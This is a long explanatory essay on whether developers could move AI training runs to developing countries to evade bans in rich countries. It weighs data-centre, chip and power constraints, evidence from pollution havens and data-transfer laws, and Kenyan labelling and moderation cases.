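# Whether AI training could move to the Global South to escape prohibitions in the Global North, and how far the location of data centres prevents it

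## The worry, and which parts of a training project are tied to a place

Developers train an AI model by using large numbers of specialised chips to process text, images or other data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's parameters until its output fits the data. This computation, called the training run, takes place in data centres, and only a few countries have many of them. If rich industrial countries (the Global North) prohibited some kinds of AI development, a developer might do the work in a developing country of Africa, Asia, Latin America or the Middle East (the Global South) whose law allowed it. The country with the prohibition is the home country, and the country where the training takes place is the host country. Choosing a place because its rules are weaker is called regulatory arbitrage.

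A Kenyan writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to work out how to do the most good, asked whether the Global South might later host harmful AI projects that the Global North had forbidden. The writer noted that large technology companies already sent content moderation and AI data work to countries such as Kenya and India, and guessed that they did so because of cheap labour, lax enforcement of labour law and fewer restrictions. One reply pointed out that what companies now outsource is labelling, the human work of tagging, rating or writing the data from which a model learns, and the writer accepted the correction. Another reply put the outsourcing down mainly to low wages and added that data centres would be much harder to move than labelling, or would at least take a long time.

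The wage explanation seems at least partly right. Outsource Accelerator, a trade publication, attributes a shift of outsourced work towards Kenya to wage growth in India and the Philippines. But rules may matter too. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates working conditions, describes a draft Kenyan law that would limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour and human-rights violations, and which 35 workers have challenged in court. A government that offers firms less liability presumably thinks they care about it. In any case, the history of labelling cannot settle the question about training. If companies went to Nairobi for the wages, their move does not show whether they would also relocate to escape a ban, since labelling has never been banned.

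AI companies make a similar prediction for the opposite purpose. OpenAI has warned that regulatory arbitrage will move AI development to places with minimal oversight, and it uses this warning to argue against regulation at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts the warning and disputes the argument. Both OpenAI and the Kenyan writer assume that training can move, but whether it can depends on what a training project is made of.

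### What ties each part to a place

**Data.** DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At roughly four bytes a token, that is about 60 terabytes, which fits on a handful of hard disks. The data is therefore physically easy to move, though copyright and privacy law may restrict who can copy it and where they can send it.

A **labelling** worker needs a computer and an account. The Pulitzer Center describes a South African who starts her day by opening her laptop, logging onto the chat service Discord and hoping for a task. Language and expertise limit who can do the work, but labelling firms can recruit wherever they find both.

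**Staff.** Few engineers are needed to design and supervise a training run, and they can operate the chips over a network from another country, so they don't have to move with them. But families, visas and share options can tie engineers to their home country, which can prosecute them if they live there. Recruiting a new team in the host country is harder. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) counts technical talent, along with chips and energy, among the things that only a few countries have at the level needed for the most advanced models.

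**Chips** are easy to transport. According to Nvidia, a board with eight of its B200 chips weighs 32 kg, so a freight aircraft could carry thousands of chips. They are harder to obtain, because buyers compete with the richest companies in the world and, for many destinations, the seller needs a government export licence. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that the United States already has about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in clusters of such chips, and China about 15%.

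The building and its power supply physically tie a training project to a place. A complete eight-chip B200 machine draws up to 14.3 kW, according to NVIDIA's specification, and the building has to remove nearly all of that as heat. How much power a site can draw depends on the local grid. In *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025) judged that in industrial districts in Querétaro, Mexico, and São Paulo, Brazil, a load of about 1 MW needs no extra permits or new equipment, while one above 10 MW typically needs its own substation and grid works.

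A shortage of power can also push computing out of a country. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) models a world in which companies build new data centres where energy is available and send the computation there over networks. In that model, the Nordic countries attract capacity that Western and Central Europe cannot easily power. So power ties training to places with spare electricity, some of which are in the North.

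A large training run keeps many chips working together for weeks. They exchange results constantly, so developers normally put them close together on very fast connections. Interruptions reduce the chips' output, but the loss is tolerable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records that its chips ran at 21% of their theoretical maximum in steady operation, and at 18% when the slow periods after restarts were included. Developers save copies of the partly trained model as they go, so they could in principle stop a run in one country and resume it in another that had suitable chips available.

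**The finished weights** are a file containing the model's trained parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, an ordinary gigabit line would carry the whole model across a border in about an hour and a half, so a developer who trains abroad does not have to stay there to use the result.

The main difficulty in moving a training project is therefore finding chips in the host country that have power, cooling and a network connection. How hard this is depends on how many chips the project needs.

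### How many chips a run needs

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it performs. A chip-day is the work one chip does in a day. It equals the chip's peak speed, multiplied by the share of that peak the run actually uses and by the 86,400 seconds in a day.

NVIDIA advertises 36 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for a board of eight B200 chips in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. That figure assumes sparsity, a way of skipping zeros that ordinary training does not exploit, and the company's own footnote halves the figure without it. Half of 36 divided among eight chips gives 2.25 × 10¹⁵ a chip. With 40% utilisation:

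2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 7.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per chip-day

Dividing the size of a training run by this number gives the chip-days it needs. The table divides the chip-days by 100 to get the number of chips needed to finish in 100 days, then calculates their electrical power at 14.3 kW for every eight chips, excluding cooling.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Chip-days | Chips for 100 days | Power | Models of about this size |
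|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 1,300 | 13 | under 30 kW | EngGPT2 (5.7 × 10²²) |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | 39,000 | 390 | 0.7 MW | Qwen-2, DeepSeek-V3 |
| 10²⁵ | 130,000 | 1,300 | 2.3 MW | Inflection-2; GPT-4 took about twice as much |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 6.4 million | 64,000 | 115 MW | Grok-3, Grok 4 |

The size of EngGPT2 comes from its developers' paper, *EngGPT2* (2026). Most of the other sizes come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI. Some are the developers' own numbers, as for Inflection-2, and some are estimates, as for GPT-4.

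Some teams have reached about the 40% assumed in the table, but others do much worse. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100 chips, the generation before the B200, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports 39–42% for small models on the related GH200. EngGPT2 averaged only about 21% in its main phase, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 18–21% on B300 chips, assuming the same peak as here. At 20%, every chip count in the table would double.

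Other factors would reduce the number of chips needed. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses a slightly higher peak, 2.5 × 10¹⁵, for chips in 72-chip racks. Training in 8-bit numbers doubles the theoretical speed, and NVIDIA projects that its new Rubin systems will train certain models with a quarter as many chips as the B200. These differences matter to a project's budget, but they are small beside the factor of 5,000 between the top and bottom rows. Two machines in a back room can do a run of 10²³ FLOP in under three months, while a run of 5 × 10²⁶ would draw more than eleven times the load at which Malagon and colleagues estimate that a Mexican or Brazilian site starts to need its own substation.

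The bottom row is also behind the current frontier. Grok 4 is the largest run on record with Epoch AI, which finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Another year of growth at that rate would bring the largest run to 32 million B200 chip-days. Most of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If a ban covered only the final run, a developer could keep the experiments at home and move only the chip-days in the table abroad. If it covered the whole line of research, the developer would have to move much more computing.

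### Four ways to move

The quickest way is to **rent chips abroad**. This would hardly change how some leading developers work. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A developer signs a contract and logs in, without exporting anything. However, the host country must already have enough suitable chips, and somebody has to give up using them. The company renting out the chips may also be from the developer's home country, whose government can order it to refuse the customer.

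A developer who cannot find enough computing capacity to rent can **build abroad**. The project is then no longer limited by existing capacity, but it needs land, a grid connection, cooling and chips imported under licence, all of which renting avoids. It also puts a large, visible asset under the control of another state, which may change its mind about the project.

**Moving the company** changes which law applies to the developer and need not involve moving any hardware. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* sceptically recounts industry testimony on AI rules warning that founders and firms will leave for the United States or Dubai. A company that re-registers in Dubai but keeps its chips in Texas may escape much of a ban that applies to companies, but little of one that applies to chips. Where the staff live matters in both cases.

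Finally, the Northern developer may obey the ban and **leave the work to a local developer** in a country without one. Malagon and colleagues give the most concrete estimate of what this would take, although they write about national self-reliance and do not discuss bans. They estimated the cost of a 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP training run, the size of DeepSeek-V3's, in Brazil and Mexico. It would cost $8–14 million with H100 chips or $19–33 million with the older A100s, and would draw between 0.4 and 1.5 MW.

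Those prices are optimistic, because the authors assume that an H100 delivers 55% of its 8-bit peak, or about 1,100 trillion operations a second. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* measured 382 to 415 trillion on the GH200, a chip of the same generation, though with much smaller models. By the authors' formula, about 350 H100s suffice for a 90-day run, though the text mistakenly gives that number for the 150-day schedule. At the measured speed, a 90-day run needs roughly 1,000 chips. At the authors' prices, these cost about $43 million in Mexico and $50 million in Brazil, which charges an import duty. Both sums are below the $52 million that the authors take as the most a government would spend, so their conclusion still holds, but the margin is small and the sums include nothing for failed attempts. The conclusion concerns a model that the authors place below the frontier.

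### Four things a ban can forbid

So far "a ban" has meant several different laws. A ban on **building data centres** stops new capacity at home but leaves training legal, so a developer can keep using existing centres or rent abroad. Of these laws, it pushes hardware elsewhere most directly, though arguably no one is evading the law when hardware moves for this reason.

A prohibition on **training above a given size** would set a limit in FLOP. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to impose extra duties, but it does not prohibit training above it. The limit determines how much hardware a developer would need to move abroad. Exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 1,300 B200 chips running for 100 days, and exceeding 10²⁶ takes about 13,000. Developers who stay below the limit have no reason to leave. A fixed limit affects more developers every year, however. Epoch AI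 identifies Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP and projects around 30 by the start of 2027.

**Making a given kind of system** is different, because the banned system may be small. Suppose a country outlaws image generators that produce sexual pictures of real people. Stable Diffusion 3, a capable image generator, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. That puts it in the top row of the table, and nearly every country has enough electricity for it. The reassuring reply on the forum, that data centres are hard to move, applies to very large training runs but hardly at all to a project this small. The Kenyan writer was worried about harmful projects, which need not be large.

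A ban on **selling or using** a system applies in the market where the customers are, regardless of where the system was trained. A developer who trained it abroad would still lose the home market, which for many products is most of the reason to train. Such a ban does little to stop a developer who wants the system for private use or for buyers elsewhere.

### Who counts as the Global South

The United Nations does not keep an official list of Global South countries. The closest equivalent is in *Classifications*, by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Its developing group includes all of Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia without Israel, Japan and South Korea, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand. The division is mainly geographical, and the results are sometimes odd. *World Economic Situation and Prospects 2026* (2026) lists both China and Singapore as developing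 economies, but UN DESA (2023), the UN's economic and social department, puts Singapore, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait in the same high-income group as Germany.

China needs separate treatment because it has the second-largest share of AI computing and leading developers of its own, so a move there would raise quite different questions from a move to Kenya. Singapore and the Gulf states are in the South by region but have wealth comparable to the North's. They can pay for chips, buildings and power on a scale that most developing countries cannot, so a claim that "the South" has room for a large training run may be true only because of them.

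Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which runs to about the middle of 2025, shows how much depends on this choice. Apart from the Chinese models, the only one of its 33 entries from a developer in a developing region is Metabrain, by the Saudi oil company Aramco, at roughly 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the Gulf is excluded, there are none. The Metabrain estimate is rough and close to the threshold, and Aramco may have rented its chips outside Saudi Arabia.

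## Why a ban might push activity abroad: the theory and the statistics from other rules

Few developing countries have produced a large model so far, but a ban in the Global North might fail even if only one of them allowed the work. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) opens with a quotation from the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, that AI governance "must be watertight everywhere". They argue that a single loophole lets dangerous work leak out or starts a race between governments to offer the weakest rules.

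Whether one permissive country is enough to defeat a ban depends on the harm the ban is meant to prevent. If a finished model could help anyone build a biological weapon, a single training run there would defeat the ban's purpose. If the purpose is to slow the industry down, a ban that stops nine developers out of ten has mostly worked. The argument also assumes that a developer can do the work in the permissive country.

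### Who might host the work, and why

Abungu and colleagues argue that developing countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil may have more influence than people suppose over whether AI causes a global catastrophe. They say such a country's domestic rules would matter if it had supercomputers or cloud data centres that could train advanced models, if its developers fine-tuned powerful open models, or if AI companies kept relying on its workers to rate what models produce. They add that developing countries have shaped international rules on climate change and intellectual property, and could do the same for AI.

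Most of their evidence about training concerns buildings and plans. India's AIRAWAT supercomputer ranked 75th in the world in 2023, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centres in India over ten years. Amazon's data centre in South Africa has its own 10 MW solar farm, and the authors accept 10 MW as a plausible minimum for a site that trains the most capable models. That much power can run about 5,600 B200 chips, which could perform roughly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. This is twice the size of GPT-4's training run but less than a tenth of Grok 4's. The solar farm's size also doesn't show how large the data centre is or whether it contains any AI chips. The evidence for Brazil is weaker. The authors cite a 2021 count in which Brazil and India had 4% of the world's data centres.

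The arguments that AI training could move abroad are more convincing about distance. Companies like to run chatbots near their users so that they answer quickly, but a training run exchanges most of its data inside the data centre, so it can be far from both users and developers. OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, trained GPT-4 in Iowa.

Abungu and colleagues expect the leading companies to keep their headquarters in the United States, and do not predict that companies will flee a ban. They conclude that American regulation is probably the main way to control these companies, even when they train in India. This considerably weakens the argument about the weakest country, because a developer would have to escape its home government as well as find a lax host.

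Host governments have a reason to be lax. Abungu and colleagues think developing countries are keener on investment than rich ones and will offer cloud companies land and tax breaks. *AI regulation (2025)*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, treats this kind of competition as a game. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. The government can tolerate evasion or step up enforcement, perhaps by extending its law beyond its borders. A company can also leave the market, as Google and Meta did in China. Companies are more likely to comply when evasion would leave them worse off than compliance.

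Lancieri and colleagues see four possible results when many countries regulate at once. Each country may keep its own rules and accept some arbitrage, or governments may harmonise their rules. Companies may adopt the strictest country's standard everywhere because it is cheaper than making several versions. Or national rules may differ so much that companies need a separate product for each market. They expect fragmentation, with some cooperation inside blocs of allies.

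Companies can respond to a strict rule by following it worldwide instead of moving away. *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* (Josephson, 2024) lists the conditions under which companies follow California's rules elsewhere too. One is that they cannot simply move beyond the state's jurisdiction.

The game sorts possibilities and contains no measurements. It doesn't single out the South. Lancieri and colleagues give the United States as their example of a country whose light regulation may attract AI companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* warns that arbitrage is harder to address without strong international coordination, but it doesn't name a destination. A European developer who wanted to escape a European ban would have little reason to choose a Southern country over the United States, so the South becomes the obvious refuge only if the United States joins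 the ban.

The European Union tries to limit arbitrage by also applying its AI Act to providers outside the Union, which makes moving less useful to anyone who wants European customers. *Red Teaming AI Policy (2025)* argues that opportunities for arbitrage remain.

### When moving pays

A developer has a financial reason to move if the project is worth more abroad, after allowing for delay and for the chance that someone stops it, than the cost of moving plus what the developer could earn by complying at home:

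(1 − q) × (1 − d)ᵗ × A > C + H

Here A is the value of the project if it goes ahead abroad without delay, q is the chance that either government stops it, t is the delay in years, and d is the share of its value that the project loses each year it is delayed. C is the cost of moving, and H is the value of complying at home. In AI, d is probably high, because training runs grow so fast that a model arriving two years late would compete with much larger ones.

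Suppose, as an invented example, that the project would be worth 100 abroad, that it loses 30% of its value with each year of delay, and that there is a 20% chance a government stops it. Renting chips costs 5 and causes no delay. Building a data centre abroad costs 15 more than building one at home and takes two or three years. A developer that stays at home gets 80 under a costly rule. Under a total ban it gets 20, the value of the best legal project that the same staff and money could support.

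| Way of moving | Value abroad after discounts | C + H under a costly rule | C + H under a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent at once | 80 | 85 (stays) | 25 (moves) |
| Build in two years | 39 | 95 (stays) | 35 (moves) |
| Build in three years | 27 | 95 (stays) | 35 (stays) |

One extra year of construction is enough to keep this developer at home, so the decision depends heavily on how long construction takes and what the lost time is worth. A local developer in the host country has no moving costs and no home ban to obey, and compares the project only with other things it could do locally.

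Three predictions follow from the inequality. The first is that mobile inputs should move before others, because they have a low C and a short t. Labelling fits this prediction, but it fits the wage explanation equally well.

New investment should move abroad before existing data centres do. A company that has already paid for a data centre at home would lose the income from it by leaving. A company that has not yet built one must pay for construction wherever it goes, so only the difference in cost between the two places counts against moving. A ban would weaken this effect if it made existing data centres useless, but a data centre that is no longer allowed to train models can usually still run them.

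Finally, a total ban should push activity abroad more strongly than a costly rule, because it removes more of H. This holds only if the other terms stay the same. But a government that cares enough to ban something will probably also try harder to stop it abroad, which raises q, and may keep the product out of its market, which lowers A.

### What pollution rules did to trade

Economists have spent decades testing a similar idea, the pollution haven hypothesis, which holds that strict environmental rules drive polluting industries to countries with lax ones. For a long time they found little evidence for it. A 1995 survey concluded that environmental rules imposed large costs on polluting industries in the United States without appreciably changing trade patterns.

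*Pollution Havens (2022)* lists four later studies of US trade, including Levinson and Taylor's *Unmasking the pollution haven effect*, and all four find that stricter American policy raises net imports. None of them examines where foreign production grows as a result.

*Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005) is the most useful study for AI because it examines which industries respond to pollution rules. Ederington, Levinson and Minier followed 382 American manufacturing industries from 1978 to 1992. They measured how strict the rules were for each industry by its firms' spending on running pollution controls, as a share of their spending on materials. They then tested whether net imports (imports minus exports, relative to what American factories shipped) rose when this share did. They controlled for tariffs, skills, capital, permanent differences between industries, and changes that affected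 all industries in a given year.

Averaged over all trade, a 20% rise in an industry's environmental costs was associated with a rise of less than 1% in its net imports, and that estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

For trade with countries outside the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, the response was about five times as large as the average and statistically significant. Trade with OECD countries showed no significant effect. This is the closest the study comes to showing a movement from North to South, but the result is somewhat fragile. When countries were grouped by the strictness of their environmental rules instead, the coefficient for the group with lax rules was less than half as large and no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

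Industries also differed in how easily they could move. Ederington and colleagues measured this in three ways: the cost of transporting the product, the value of an industry's buildings and other structures relative to its shipments, and how tightly its firms cluster. The table gives the percentage rise in net imports that goes with a 1% rise in environmental costs.

| Industry | Response of net imports |
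|---|---|
| Hard to move on all three measures | 0.04% |
| Typical on all three | about 0.2% |
| Easy to move on all three | 0.32% |

(The paper's text describes these changes as decreases in net imports, but the positive coefficients in its tables mean that imports rise.)

Capital in structures mattered most. Cement works, glassworks and pulp mills have a lot of it, while publishers and bicycle makers have little. Transport costs made a difference when the authors tested them alone, but not reliably once they included structures. Clustering made no measurable difference. AI companies cluster heavily around San Francisco, and this study doesn't support the idea that clustering will keep them there, although the authors admit their measure of it is crude.

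The industries with the highest pollution costs tended to be the ones that could not easily leave. This helps explain why they seemed to react less to environmental rules than other industries did, even though their higher costs would be expected to make them react more. The difference largely disappeared once the authors allowed for how easily each industry could move.

The evidence therefore supports the first prediction well. It gives the second some indirect support, since heavy investment in structures seems to keep an industry from moving. More direct evidence on new plants comes from the US Clean Air Act, which imposes stricter rules on counties with dirty air. Early research found almost no effect on where polluting companies opened factories, but later research typically finds that the stricter rules deter new factories. However, these companies could build in another American county,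 which is much easier than building in another country.

A large training run depends on a building and power supply that are hard to move, but the finished model costs almost nothing to send. Office and computing machines are also among the industries with the lowest transport costs in the study. Since structures counted for more than transport, the results suggest that a developer who has to build will be slow to leave. They suggest much less about a developer who rents, because none of the 382 industries could rent a finished factory in another country and operate it over a network from home.

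Even in manufacturing, there was no general move abroad. Ederington and colleagues studied why American manufacturing had shifted towards cleaner industries. If the country had simply sent its dirty production abroad, its imports should have become dirtier, but they also shifted towards cleaner industries.

### What data rules did to data centres

Factories are an imperfect stand-in for data centres, which Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026) study directly in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*. The paper examines rules that limit the transfer of personal data to other countries. These rules should pull computing into the country that regulates, which is the opposite of the effect a training ban might have.

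Kässi and Lehdonvirta counted data centre openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. They used a language model to rate how strictly each country's law restricts data transfers, from 0 (no restriction) to 6 (official approval required for every transfer). During this period, 71 countries adopted a law rated 4 or higher, roughly as strict as the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR. They compared openings before and after each adoption with openings in countries that never adopted such a law or had not yet done so.

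Across all countries, a strict law was followed by about 0.7 extra data centres a year, a rise of 21%, but the uncertainty was larger than the estimate. The effect was clearer in countries whose industries sell mostly to final consumers and so presumably handle more personal data. These countries gained about 1.3 extra data centres a year, or 33%. Countries with below-median GDP gained almost none.

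To explain this, the authors model the law as a quota. If computing costs 1 abroad and 1.5 at home, and the law requires 40% of it to be done at home, the average price rises to 1.2. Companies then buy less computing in total, but they may buy more at home. Whether they do depends on how much more expensive computing is at home and how strongly demand responds to price.

Several checks support a causal reading. Before the rules were tightened, openings in the countries that tightened them had not been growing faster than elsewhere. Cryptocurrency data centres, which handle no personal data, showed no effect. The estimated effect also grew when only stricter laws were counted. This is the closest these studies come to testing the prediction that a ban pushes more activity abroad than a costly rule does, but the paper advises caution because few countries have laws that strict.

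The numbers are not very firm. When the authors corrected for testing several groups of countries, the result for consumer-oriented economies was no longer significant unless they also limited the influence of extreme values. The ratings of the laws are uncertain too. In a draft from January 2026, Kässi and Lehdonvirta counted 63 countries with strict laws and gave the United States as an example of level 3. Three months later, they counted 71 and gave the United States as an example of level 0.

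If the result holds, it shows that law can change where companies put new data centres, as the second prediction requires. The study covers only openings, so it doesn't show whether existing data centres stay where they are. Abungu and colleagues had suggested that data rules might force AI companies to train in countries such as India, whose data they cannot do without. The study found no response in smaller economies, which is evidence against this happening in most of the South. But the data centres in the study mostly served local customers, and small economies have few of them. A developer escaping a ban would not need local customers, only power, chips and permission.

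The same difference limits the study's evidence on displacement. Kässi and Lehdonvirta found no sign that a strict law in one country changed the number of data centres opening in its neighbours. They did not test for moves between continents, which they think unlikely because distant data centres respond too slowly to users. Training doesn't have that constraint. They also don't distinguish ordinary servers from the specialised chips used for frontier training, and they note that a data rule could bring many new data centres to a country while its companies continued to train abroad.

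### From a costly rule to a ban

All of these studies measure the effects of rules that made an activity more expensive. For the average industry in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, pollution control cost about 1% of what the industry spent on materials. Most of the strict data laws still let companies send data abroad under certain conditions. A ban removes the whole legal return on the forbidden project, so scaling up the responses to these smaller changes would not show its effect. The studies therefore probably understate the pressure a ban would create to move abroad.

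The pollution studies may well overstate how easily an AI developer could move abroad. They cover industries in which a manufacturer that moved could buy equipment from many suppliers, whereas an AI developer depends on a few chip makers. A government that wanted to enforce its ban abroad could refuse those chip makers export licences, which would lengthen the delay and raise the chance of stopping the project after the developer had left. The pollution data include nothing comparable. The closest precedents are probably China's ban on Bitcoin mining and the American controls on chip exports to China, since both restricted computing itself.

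An average over hundreds of industries is also the wrong statistic for judging some bans. When a ban aims to reduce the total amount of an activity, a weak average response is encouraging, because most of the activity stays where the law can reach it. But a ban meant to prevent one dangerous model fails if even a single developer finds it worthwhile to move, and that developer may be very different from the average.

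## How labelling work has moved: case reports

The theory predicts that mobile inputs move first, so labelling should leave a country before any other part of AI development. The case reports show that labelling can leave within days, but the reasons it leaves are less clear. The best-documented departures were from Kenya, which is itself in the Global South, where workers had begun to complain or sue.

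Some of these cases concern content moderation rather than labelling. Moderators check posts on a social network and remove those that break its rules, while labellers produce data for training models. The same contractors often do both.

### What a labelling contract needs

A client that wants data labelled needs laptops, an internet connection, workers who know the language, and a contractor to recruit, check and pay them. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report from Germany's state-owned development agency, describes two main ways of organising this work. On an online platform, people in many countries work as independent contractors and are paid by the task. An outsourcing firm employs people in an office, mostly on short contracts. The client can leave by closing accounts on the platform or ending its contract with the firm.

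Platforms can also find new workers quickly. One platform, Mindrift, celebrated reaching 10,000 members, and a worker told the Pulitzer Center that there was definitely not enough work for so many. In September 2025, Uber started a pilot that let ride-hailing drivers in 12 Indian cities do labelling and similar tasks, according to GIZ. With so many people available, a platform could probably stop using workers in a whole country and still get its work done.

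Nobody seems to know how many people do this work. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) cites a World Bank estimate of 150 to 430 million data workers, which probably includes many people who do other online work. GIZ relies on existing research and on consultations with experts and labour groups in Africa and Asia, so it gives a better picture of working conditions than of the number of workers. It reports contracts of less than six months and pay as low as $1.50 to $2 an hour. Some Kenyan employers set contracts to expire just before workers would qualify for regular employment benefits, which presumably also makes the workers cheaper to dismiss.

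WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports on a survey of 57 Kenyan data workers. The men had earned about $200 from their main platform or employer in the previous month, and the women somewhat less. Most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but by WageIndicator's calculation only two in ten men and none of the women earned enough to cover their living and work costs. The respondents volunteered for the survey during mass layoffs, so they may not be typical.

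### Remotasks closes its Kenyan accounts

Remotasks is a labelling platform owned by Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data to AI developers. Okinyi (2024), in *Impact of Remotasks’ Closure on Kenyan Workers*, traces the platform's departure from Kenya to December 2023, when AirTM, the service that paid the workers, told them it was investigating their Remotasks earnings. AirTM later froze their accounts and returned the money to Remotasks. Okinyi had worked for the platform and interviewed others who had.

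In the week of 8 March 2024, Remotasks emailed its Kenyan workers to say that it would stop operating in their location on that date, and by the following Tuesday its website was blocking users, according to Citizen Digital's *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site*. The platform also cut off workers in Nigeria and Pakistan that month, Gold reported in *Computerworld*. Okinyi writes that it closed thousands of accounts in African countries.

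The email gave no specific reason for the closure (Wanga, 2024, *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations*). Remotasks' parent company later told AFP that it had reduced its presence in Kenya, but that it had closed labellers' accounts for breaking its rules and had paid for all completed tasks. Workers dispute that they were paid everything they had earned. According to CBS News, the closure came as workers were starting to complain in public. Those complaints may have contributed, but complaints in Kenya don't obviously explain why the company also left Nigeria and Pakistan. It is also unclear whether the company left to avoid a lawsuit, since the legal action that Kenya's Data Labelers Association was considering concerned the closure itself.

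Fraud is another possible explanation, and it would fit the investigation into payments three months earlier. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a WhatsApp group, run by someone with a Kenyan phone number, that offered verified accounts for Outlier, a sister company of Remotasks. The accounts were registered in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. *Moving toward truly responsible AI development in the global AI market* (Okolo and Tano, 2024) reports that some workers also hide their location to get around prejudice against African labour. A platform that struggles to verify its workers may find it easier to shut out whole countries. But this also gives people there a reason to buy foreign accounts, so some of the work may never have left Kenya.

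These reports show how fast a platform can leave a country, but not where Remotasks sent the tasks afterwards or whether another country gained the work.

### Meta's moderators, from Nairobi to Accra

Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco, moderated Facebook posts for Meta in Nairobi from 2019 to 2023. Some moderators earned as little as $1.50 an hour, according to TIME, although Sama says it paid four times the local minimum wage. Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, says Sama dismissed him for trying to form a union. He sued Sama and Meta in May 2022, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit*.

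On 10 January 2023, Sama announced that it would stop moderating content in March and concentrate on labelling. It expected to cut about 200 jobs, according to the news site Context, though later reports said 260. Its contract with Meta had been worth $3.9 million in 2022, and Meta gave the work to Majorel, a Luxembourg firm, as Condia reported. Majorel planned to do the work in Nairobi, so at this point Meta was changing contractors without leaving Kenya.

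Sources disagree about who ended the arrangement. According to a press report carried by Blueprint, a person familiar with the operation said that Meta had pushed Sama to continue for longer than Sama wanted. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ, 2025) says that Meta cancelled the deal after the Kenyan operation led to lawsuits. Meta had also announced 11,000 job cuts worldwide two months earlier, but saving money doesn't explain why it immediately hired a replacement.

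Elliott (2023) reported in *Meta Is Being Sued in Kenya, Again* that many of Sama's moderators applied to Majorel, Meta's new contractor, and heard nothing. They alleged that Meta had told Majorel not to hire them, and more than 180 joined a court challenge. A Kenyan court temporarily barred Meta from using Majorel and barred Sama from making anyone redundant, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Meta-Majorel partnership blocked by Kenyan court*. Foxglove (2025), a British campaign group that supported the moderators, says Meta left Kenya altogether instead of obeying the order.

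In April 2025, TBIJ and the *Guardian* revealed that the moderation was now in Ghana, where another contractor, Teleperformance, was running it from a location Meta had kept secret. Foxglove identified the building as the Octagon in Accra.

Of all the cases, this one is the best evidence that work left a country because workers had sued. But the court order had blocked the contractor that Meta wanted to use in Nairobi, so Meta may have moved to keep posts moderated, to avoid Kenyan courts, or both. The reports don't include the Accra office's opening date, so we can't tell how long the move took. If Meta hoped to avoid litigation, the move only partly succeeded, and Du and Okolo report that the company now faces lawsuits in Ghana over moderators' conditions.

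### What the Kenyan courts decided

Meta argued in the moderators' cases that nobody could sue it in Kenya, because it had no activities there and was not their direct employer. A labour court rejected this argument in April 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that ruling in September 2024, as reported in TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*. But the appeal judges did not uphold an order that suspended the sackings and required the companies to keep paying salaries, so the moderators didn't get their jobs back while they waited.

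Moderators suing Meta in Kenya are still waiting for their cases to be decided, after the labour court postponed its expected rulings in February 2026 (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026). The court has since ruled for 187 moderators on a procedural matter, ordering a Meta director to be cross-examined about a statement she made for the company. allAfrica reported this as a victory for the workers, but the court had not yet set a date for the next hearing. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) reports that about 200 moderators are seeking $1.6 billion and another 30 have sued for 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million). In November 2026, a rights group was still calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, 2026).

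Another case shows how outsourced work can bring a foreign company under local law. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan institute accuse Meta of amplifying hateful posts during the war in Tigray. Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the court accepted jurisdiction because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when they filed the petition. Sama stopped moderating three months after the filing, too late to keep Meta out of this case. Stopping might still protect Meta from similar claims later.

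### The layoffs of 2026

After Sama gave up content moderation, it continued to label data for Meta. In February 2026, some of its workers told two Swedish newspapers that they were labelling footage from Meta's smart glasses that showed people having sex and using the toilet. Within two months, Meta had ended the contract. On 16 April, Sama gave 1,108 employees in Nairobi six days' notice, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026).

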